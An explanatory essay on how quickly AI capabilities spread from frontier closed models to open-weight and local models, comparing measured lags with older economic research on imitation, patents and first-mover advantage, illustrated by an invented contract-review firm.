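# How quickly AI capabilities spread from frontier products to general tools, and what that does to firms' advantages

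## What it means for an AI capability to spread

An AI capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as fixing a software bug or summarising a contract. New capabilities usually appear first in a few expensive or specialised products. Within months, similar capabilities tend to reach rival systems, models that anyone can download, and cheap or free assistants. This spread to more suppliers and cheaper products is called diffusion. Firms that build or sell AI products have to consider how long they will have a new capability to themselves and what will still earn money once everyone else has it.

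AI products run on models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the program on text and other data. A model version is one fixed set of trained parameters, released on one date under one name. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, point out that a model from 2024 works as well now as it did at launch, so any loss in its value comes from newer models. Those models have raised the frontier, which is the highest capability available from any publicly offered model at a given date.

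### The usual stages

Marlow, an invented firm, sells software that flags risky clauses in contracts. A company about to sign a supply agreement uploads the document, and the software marks clauses such as one that lets the supplier raise prices without notice or one that renews the deal automatically for two years. In this example, the standard is to catch nine in ten of the clauses an experienced lawyer would mark, with few false alarms.

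At first no model can do this on request, so Marlow builds around one. It adds code that cuts the contract into clauses, a written standard for each type of clause, instructions that its staff have refined over months, and a second check on every answer. Engineers call this supporting software "scaffolding". Marlow sells a specialised product, and for the moment nobody else has one as good.

Then a leading developer releases a stronger model. A lawyer pastes the whole contract into that developer's general-purpose tool (an AI assistant or platform sold for many tasks rather than one), types a sentence asking for risky clauses, and gets results as good as Marlow's. The blogger solresol, who described this sequence in July 2026, guesses that careful scaffolding gives a lead of about nine months before a plain request to a frontier model works as well.

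The model behind the assistant is closed, so users can reach it only through its developer's service or a licensed reseller. Its developer is the only one offering this level of capability until another closed developer matches it. Rivals sometimes catch up faster through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Once two or three closed models can do the job, buyers can use competing offers to negotiate better terms, and so can Marlow, which rents its own model from one of these developers.

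The next stage is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People often call them open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the narrower term because most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap between the best closed and the best open models at four months in early 2026. This stage matters particularly to law firms. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that their duty of confidentiality to clients makes them wary of sending documents to someone else's servers. Running a model on the firm's own machines removes that worry, but the largest open models usually need a rack of specialised chips that, by solresol's account, start at $20,000 each.

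Cheap services follow, usually because developers get the same result from smaller models. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. The longest contract in the test set that Liu and colleagues used runs past 300,000 characters, or very roughly 75,000 tokens. At the $2 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 in 2025, processing it once cost about 15 cents. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Many everyday tasks are already free to the user.

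In the last stage, the capability runs on a single computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the practical gap may be longer, because developers more often tune small open models to particular tests. Ordinary office PCs take longer still to catch up. By then a solo lawyer can check contracts offline on their own computer, and the technology that was once exclusive to Marlow costs roughly as much as the electricity to run it.

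### Skipped and reversed stages

Many capabilities do not follow this order. LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, builds its product on general models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026). In that case, the general model came first. This can happen repeatedly, with each stronger general model used to build another round of specialised products.

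Stages can also happen at once. Liu and colleagues tested four closed models on contract clauses in 2025, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4.1, scored 0.644 against the larger model's 0.641. No rival model in the test, closed or open, came close to either score. So on this task, the cheaper version matched the larger model before any competitor did.

Some stages in the spread of a capability are reversible. The developer of a closed model can raise its price, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after about sixteen months. For a firm that hopes to keep a capability scarce, the release of a capable open-weight model is the one irreversible step. As Tse and colleagues stress, a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

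### How to tell that a rival has caught up

The usual way to test whether a second model has a capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. ContractEval tests roughly the job that Marlow's software does. It pairs each of 102 real commercial contracts with questions about 41 types of clause, such as what the renewal term is, which gives more than 4,100 pairs. For each pair, the model must return the relevant sentences or report that the contract has none. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked the correct passages, supervised by experienced lawyers.

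Liu and colleagues count a flag as correct only if the answer covers the whole of the passage that the students marked. They then combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real clauses that it finds. The headline score, F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which equals 1 for a perfect result and drops sharply if either part is poor. A model that was right in nine flags out of ten but found only half of the clauses would score 0.64, about what GPT-4.1 managed.

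The closed models in the test came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the open ones were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, but the scores still illustrate how much depends on the stated standard. With a threshold of 0.6, only OpenAI had the capability in mid-2025. At 0.5, it had already reached Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits easily on a gaming graphics card, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro just missed at 0.497. Gemini came first on another measure in the same study, which scored how closely the returned text matched the marked passage without padding.

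The capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a given score on a test and a later model matching it. The later model is open-weight unless stated otherwise. Each lag figure applies only to one test and one score, so the lag could be four months on a general index and much longer on a test of contract work.

Closed models are also hard to compare with open ones because an outsider may be comparing a product with a bare model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that takes in text and puts out text, possibly with several models inside and extra processing before and after. An open-weight release consists of the weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and enough code to run them.

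### Capability, product and use

The gap between a bare model and a product is even wider for a customer. Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026) gives LegalOn's own list of what its product adds to the model: legal content, review design, evaluation, coordination of several models, product decisions and extensive repeated testing. Marlow would offer a similar list, and a prospective customer should remember that it comes from a vendor. LegalOn reports that its product beat the general models on all 21 types of contract provision in 3,282 reviews. But LegalOn ran the comparison itself, and it gave each general model the full contract and every guideline at once, for a single pass, while its own product reviewed the contract provision by provision. The comparison shows that the finished product beats the bare model, but not how much of the lead would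 remain if a customer's own staff split up the contract in the same way.

Adoption is the actual use of an available capability by people and firms, and it often lags far behind diffusion, the spread of the ability to supply it. solresol points out that people can have free access to AI tools and still not use them. Marlow's customers might keep paying for a year after a free assistant can do the same work, because nobody in the legal department has tried it or the security team has not approved it. During that year, diffusion would have ended Marlow's exclusivity but hardly reduced its revenue.

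Much of the public evidence on adoption comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from dozens of AI labs. A developer connects a program to OpenRouter once. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developer can then change models by editing a single string of text, and pays the model maker's posted price per token plus a small fee. OpenRouter (2026) put its traffic at more than 10 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, when it announced that it would join the payments company Stripe. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) gives 250 trillion for the last full week of November, or about 36 trillion a day, more than three times the August rate.

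Even within these data, which type of model leads in adoption depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are largely developers who want to be able to switch, and by November, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task accounted for 79% of the marketplace's tokens. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the consumer apps that model developers run themselves. Zhang and colleagues expect these two groups to differ from OpenRouter's customers in opposite directions. Big companies that have tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly, while in a consumer app the developer usually changes the default model on release day and the users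 move with it. The data also don't include customers such as a law firm with an annual subscription to Marlow.

### What a firm can keep

A firm has a competitive advantage when it earns more than its rivals for a reason they cannot quickly copy. Marlow's initial advantage came from the capability itself. Such an advantage lasts only as long as the firm's lead time, the period in which it has a capability that its rivals lack.

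After that, the capability may become a commodity, meaning that several suppliers offer nearly identical versions and buyers choose mainly on price. Open-weight models come closest to this, since several hosting companies often compete to sell access to the same model.

A firm's complementary assets are whatever it needs besides the technology to earn money from it, such as customers, infrastructure and support. The economist David Teece gave the idea its standard form in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), arguing that where imitation is easy, the owners of complementary assets may collect the profits instead of the innovator. His later paper *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* gives the example of an inventor who cannot manufacture a product well and loses to a follower who can. In Marlow's market, the follower might be whichever company already supplies the law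 firms' document software, even if it invented nothing.

A customer's switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. A developer on OpenRouter may only have to edit that one string and do some testing. A law firm that has spent a year loading its negotiating positions into Marlow's software and training forty associates to use it has a much higher switching cost, so Marlow may be able to keep charging for some time after the capability becomes free.

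## How fast rivals copied new technology before AI

How long Marlow keeps its lead depends on how quickly other firms can catch up. Economists studied how fast rivals copy new technology for decades before AI software was sold. Most of their evidence comes from American manufacturers, whose rivals often needed new equipment to copy them. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a lag of a few months in AI is unusual.

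Some of these studies measure how soon rivals learned how a product worked, others how long they needed to make their own version, and others when they started selling one. These events can be far apart. A competitor's engineer who watches a demonstration of Marlow's software might guess in an afternoon that it checks every answer twice. Her firm could need a year to write equally good standards for each type of clause, and another year to persuade law firms to buy the result.

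### How soon rivals found out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), reports that for products the median answer was six to twelve months in nine of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed.

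A leaked decision to develop a product can do as much damage as a leaked design, because development is slow. Rivals typically hear about a product that takes three years to develop when the work is between a third and a half done.

Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, list the usual ways rivals learn about a new technology: employees who change jobs, research publications, informal technical talk (sometimes through customers), factory tours, and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). Manufacturing processes tend to spread more slowly than products, because a firm can keep its factory closed to outsiders but has to show its product to customers, some of whom will be competitors.

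Even so, rivals had to do much of the learning themselves. When Levin and colleagues asked research managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's new product, independent research averaged highest, at 5.0 on a scale of one to seven. Reverse engineering averaged 4.8, and conversations with the innovator's employees only 3.6. A firm with no research of its own would have had trouble using information that leaked.

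### What it cost to copy

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study in which he and his co-workers estimated the cost of legally copying 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They counted everything the imitator spent up to launch, including applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, equipment, and the start-up costs of manufacturing and marketing. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as creating the original and took about 70% as long.

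Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. In those cases, the innovator often had better know-how from practical experience with related products, which patents did not disclose and outsiders could not quickly acquire. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates.

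Mansfield's time ratio counts the imitator's time from the start of its own research, so the innovator's lead in the market also depends on when that research begins. Suppose an innovator takes 36 months to develop a product and the imitator, at 70%, needs about 25. A rival that starts when it hears of the decision to develop the product, in month 12 to 18, launches one to seven months after the innovator. A rival that waits until a year after the launch, when it understands the product in detail, launches about three years behind. The same copying speed can therefore leave the innovator with a lead of one month or three years, though this calculation is rough because it combines averages from two different samples.

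Patents often did little to slow imitation. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent typically added 11% to the cost of copying, with a median of about 30% for prescription drugs and about 7% for electronics and machinery. They believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

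Firms kept innovating anyway. According to Mansfield, they did so mainly because they expected a new product to pay off even if imitators arrived within a few years.

### What managers relied on for protection

Levin and colleagues surveyed a much wider range of industries. They received 650 replies from research managers at publicly traded American companies, a response rate of about 42%, covering 130 lines of manufacturing business. Managers described what was typical of their industry rather than their own company, so they didn't have to reveal company secrets. They rated six ways of protecting the returns from an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The "learning curve" in the table is the advantage a firm gains as experience makes it better at production.

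| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Managers rated sales and service as the best way to protect products, slightly ahead of lead time and well ahead of patents. Levin and colleagues noted that this fits Teece's argument about complementary assets. The drug industry was the only one in which most respondents rated product patents above every other method. Drug makers gave them an average score of 6.5, compared with 3.4 from computer makers. This is probably because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, while lawyers can argue for years over whether two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. In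 60% of industries, managers gave a score above five to the problem of competitors legally "inventing around" a patent.

The managers also estimated how long a competitor would need to copy an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The next table sorts 129 industries by the median answer for new products.

| Type of new product | Under 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or not possible in time |
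|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 18 | 67 | 39 | 5 |
| Typical, patented | 5 | 39 | 72 | 13 |
| Major, unpatented | 3 | 22 | 89 | 15 |
| Major, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 57 |

In two thirds of industries, a competitor could match a typical unpatented product within a year. Major products usually took one to three years to match. In just over half of the industries, copying a typical unpatented product cost no more than half of the original research budget, while copying a major patented one usually cost more than three quarters. Some products, such as guided missiles and food-processing machinery, were expensive to copy with or without a patent, presumably because they were so complicated.

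Few firms could copy a new product at all. The usual answer was that three to five competitors could copy a major product and six to ten could copy a typical one.

Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well lead time protected firms in an industry and how slow copying was there. No statistically significant correlation exceeded 0.15. They concluded that a head start can be profitable even when copying is fairly quick and cheap. A firm that arrives first may use the time to sign up customers and cut its costs, and it can keep both advantages after the copies appear.

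The survey has weaknesses. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that one person's five may be another's four or six. He also found that answers about sales efforts, secrecy and learning curves differed little between industries, and argued that these questions were about "different ways of succeeding". A government can at least change patents, whereas telling a firm to have a longer lead is not much help.

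The sample also left out companies without publicly traded shares, which excluded most start-ups. Levin and colleagues suspected that patents matter more to such firms, which often cannot afford a large sales and service operation. A company like Marlow would probably not have received a questionnaire. The high score for sales and service may be bad news for a small firm, since its larger rivals have the sales force.

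### How soon competitors entered the market

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a new product's commercial introduction and the first entry by later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average interval fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. These intervals may be longer than the time rivals needed to copy the products, because a firm that can copy a product may still decide not to sell one.

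Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. Growing markets also helped, since a bigger market has room for more sellers. Mansfield reports a similar acceleration inside multinational companies. Among the technologies that American firms passed to their subsidiaries in developed countries, the share less than five years old rose from about 27% in the 1960s to about 75% between 1969 and 1978.

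Still, 3.4 years is much longer than the year or so in which Mansfield's firms expected a design to leak. This is partly because Agarwal and Gort studied major innovations, which were harder to copy. Another reason is probably that a rival may want to see whether the product sells before building a plant to make it.

Customers could take even longer to adopt a new technology than rivals took to copy it. Mansfield found that important new techniques in coal, steel, railroads and brewing generally took more than ten years after their first commercial use to reach all the major firms, and in some cases took decades.

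### Pioneers that kept their lead

A pioneer may keep its advantage after competitors arrive. Lieberman and Montgomery define first-mover advantage as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early, such as higher profit, a larger market share or better odds of survival. In their account, the pioneer may have technology that rivals cannot copy, or may have taken scarce resources such as good locations or a place in customers' minds. It may also benefit from switching costs, or from network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

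Rivals can very easily copy a money market mutual fund, which invests customers' cash in safe short-term debt. Yet the first firm to offer a given type of fund had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. Similarly, a study of discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, found that the pioneer kept an advantage in shoppers' perceptions even though the chains' stores were essentially alike.

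Lieberman and Montgomery cite work by Boulding and Christen, who used a large database of business results and found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years. After that, the pioneers were less profitable. They still had a larger market share, but their costs were higher.

Other research found much worse results for pioneers. Golder and Tellis studied the history of 36 product categories and found that 47% of market pioneers failed, compared with 8% of early market leaders. Those leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, according to *Market Entry and Diffusion*, course notes that summarise the study. If that is right, a firm is often best off letting others enter first and make the mistakes.

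Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a late entrant in copiers. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers, which they regard as the relevant market. Marlow could likewise be a pioneer in AI contract review or a latecomer in legal software, depending on how its market is defined. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts that Golder and Tellis also found that many of the "pioneers" in earlier research had not been first.

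Survivor bias is another possible problem. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a market, five go bankrupt, and the other five each end up with a 30% share. A researcher who studies only companies still in business will find that pioneers hold 30% on average, but the average across all ten is 15%.

*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* compared the methods and results of many earlier tests and found little evidence that leaving out failed firms changed the conclusions. The choice of measure mattered much more. Tests based on market share were far more likely to find an advantage than tests based on profit or survival. Tests were also far more likely to find one if they used individually selected industries or ignored how strong the entrants were as competitors. Ignoring competitive strength is a serious gap, because a well-run company may both enter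 early and do well for reasons unrelated to its timing.

A large share of a market may not be worth much if prices are collapsing, so the profit studies are most relevant to a firm that wants to know whether its lead will earn money. There are fewer of these studies, and their results are more mixed.

### The closest match for AI

Agarwal and Gort studied entirely new kinds of product, so their interval ends when the first competitor enters a market with a single seller. The capability lag also runs from one supplier's release to another's, but a higher benchmark score usually reflects an improvement to something that several developers already sell.

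Levin and colleagues' estimates for a typical unpatented product are a better comparison. The four-month gap that Epoch AI gives for early 2026 is short by that standard but not unprecedented, since managers in 18 of the 129 industries put the copying time at under six months in the 1980s. Those estimates also covered more of the process, because they included the time until the copy could make a real difference in the market. An open-weight model that has just matched a score may still need hosting, testing and customers before it can do that.

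## How long a frontier AI capability stays exclusive

How long a frontier AI capability stays exclusive depends on who is catching up. Other developers of closed models often match a new frontier model within weeks. Open-weight models usually take three to seven months to catch up, and may take up to ten months on tests whose questions their developers have not seen. Models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card take six to twelve months.

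### Other closed models

Epoch AI compares models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The index assigns each benchmark two numbers, the ability a model needs to score 50% on it and how sharply scores rise with ability. A statistical procedure then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results, even if the model hasn't taken every test. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

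On Epoch AI's index, one closed developer often leads the others only briefly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Anthropic passed that model eight weeks later, on the same day that OpenAI released a slightly stronger one. Google overtook both companies two weeks after that. These leads were all under two points, well inside the index's margin of error, so the three companies are better described as level for that period. Some leads last longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in early March 2026, and six weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 156.2.

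The pattern continued through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched its score of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By then, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. So Marlow can usually find a second closed supplier of the same capability within a few months.

### Counting back from an open-weight model

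Most research on the capability lag concerns open-weight models. The basic method is to take the score of the best open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days since that closed model came out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between frontier and open-weight models using the Progress Index, a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December.

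Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get any worse in those 29 days. It still scored 337, and Fable 5.1 was still the first closed model to have reached that score. The lag grew because the date moved on and nobody had released a better open-weight model. It would have grown by the same 29 days even if the closed developers had released nothing in November. (In fact Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.)

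The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier grows by one day every day and drops only when a stronger open-weight model appears. Suppose a new open-weight leader arrives every 60 days, and each is 60 days behind the frontier on release. The lag climbs from 60 to 120 days before each drop, so it averages 90. An estimate based only on release days will therefore show a shorter lag than an average over all days, even if both use the same scores.

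Release-day lags also vary a lot. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, in December 2026.

### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on its index by an average of three and a half months, which it rounded to three. The 90% confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. For its May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

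The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, with the closed models that had the most similar results. The evaluation group METR instead measures the length of task a model can finish, based on how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data for open and closed models.

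| Test | Date of estimate | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | Average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | Average over every day, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Time from the first closed model to pass each score to the first open-weight one | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | The same | 8 to 10 months |
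| AISI's cyberattack tests | July 2026 | Age of the closed models with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla on length of task | September 2026 | Trends fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | Scores on 60 photos from three builds | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | Age of the closed frontier at the best open-weight score | 6 to 7 months |
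| Raschka on the Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model on that day | 3.1 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how strictly researchers define a match. Epoch AI recalculates its index on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This lenient test gives a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

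The measured lag can depend heavily on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. It scored 128 on Epoch AI's index in October 2025, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama came out. Epoch AI treated this as a tie, so by that measure the lag was zero for a few weeks in 2024. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Epoch AI's average lag of three and a half months includes both cases.

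The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Kimi K3 was five to seven weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2026 and about five months behind on a preliminary ECI score, by scaling01's calculations. Raschka's 95 days on the Progress Index falls in between. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 did very well on them. On FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

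The model looked even better in Moonshot's own launch results, where it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. A law firm that wanted to use the model to read 300-page agreements would have learned little from these results.

Developers can also tune their models to public tests. They may fail to remove the questions from the training data, or train on exercises that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks make both harder, and the open-weight lag on them was almost twice as long as on public ones in the spring of 2026. Closed developers have the same temptation, but they have more paying customers to tell them what goes wrong in real work. Hosting may also explain part of the difference, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside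 companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Saturation has the opposite effect, making lags measured on old benchmarks too short. Once most models have nearly solved a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. If a closed model scores 96% and an open-weight one 95%, the remaining questions may simply be faulty, and the two will look equally capable even if one is much better at harder work.

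Some capabilities may take longer to copy than others. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks to test on.

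The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that cyberattack skills spread faster than general ability in the case of GLM-5.2, the reverse of what the table suggests. It rated the model's general ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and its cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The estimates are so close that the differences between them probably reflect the choice of tests more than the type of skill.

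All these estimates leave out models that developers have built but not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the model has about the same ECI score as Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. That version may not have been final, but if it was close, Anthropic had the capability for about three and a half months before these estimates start counting the lag. This doesn't matter to customers, who couldn't buy the model, but it matters a great deal to Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic could use the model internally during that time.

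### Months behind and how far behind

A lag in months does not show how much better the leading models are. A model six months behind may be almost as good as the best ones if progress is slow, but may be unable to do the most valuable work if progress is fast.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) updates the cyber results but does not give the gap in months. It compares the models directly, with the closed models' safeguards switched off. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest closed models.

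In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. At the highest level of success, the attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best closed models reached that level on about 20 of 41 flaws. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in those tests, reached it on none, so it could not have replaced a closed model for someone who needed that capability.

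Mozilla's figures allow a rough conversion between the two kinds of gap. The length of task that closed models can handle has doubled about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The ratio between the two is

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

so the closed models can finish tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, which is scaling01's figure for software work, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. Open-weight models could therefore keep exactly the same distance in months and still fall further behind in what they can do.

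The same arithmetic raises doubt about Epoch AI's four months. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate put the average gap at eight ECI points, and it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take almost seven months, which is closer to the six months from the stricter rule. By 1 September the gap had narrowed to five points, according to Mozilla, or a little over four months at the same rate.

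### Frontier performance on one graphics card

Epoch AI estimates, from four measures, that frontier AI capabilities take six to twelve months to reach models that run on a single gaming card. The average lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 7.3 on a broad test of knowledge, 7.4 on graduate-level science questions and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Only LM Arena measures what users prefer, so a year is probably the better guide for a customer.

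However, small models were catching up with the frontier on LM Arena, where their scores rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. Newer cards and models have come out since August 2025.

The card's memory limits the size of model it can run, because the memory has to hold the model's parameters, a cache of the text in use, and some overhead. The largest card in the study had 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). A model with 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte each, takes up 20 gibibytes. The cache for a text of 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6 and overhead takes 2, which leaves about 1.2 spare.

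This is a serious restriction for long documents. A 75,000-token contract would need a cache of about 60 gibibytes, twice the card's memory, unless the software compressed the cache or split the contract into pieces. The solo lawyer who wants to check contracts offline may have a good enough model but still need some of Marlow's scaffolding to use it.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a trend line through open models' lag behind frontier models on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. The title of the post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), was a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka's calculation, for the same 3 December, put the best open-weight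 model 93 days behind.

The strongest case for a shrinking lag comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend line is misleading because each benchmark suits the models of its time, so they divide the history into three eras and use a different set of about four benchmarks for each. In every era, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and gets well ahead, and other developers then work out how to reproduce it.

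In the first era, when developers mainly made models larger, Llama 2 scored 39.9 in July 2023 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model caught up until July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek matched it after 8.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues date the third era, that of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

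This is a good description of what happened to three important breakthroughs, but I would not extrapolate it.

The result rests on only three cases and depends on which model the lag is measured from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third between the second and third eras. Cloutier and colleagues also admit that they still use Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined measure.

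Their measure also leaves out the leaders' continued progress. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a frontier model every 51 days on average in the third era, down from every 213 days in the first. Each breakthrough may therefore stay exclusive for less time while followers stay about as far behind the newest model.

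Other evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from between six and ten months in most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index rose slightly, from three and a half months to four. Across the 17 public and private benchmarks in the table, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. The lag seems to rise and fall with each release rather than shrink steadily.

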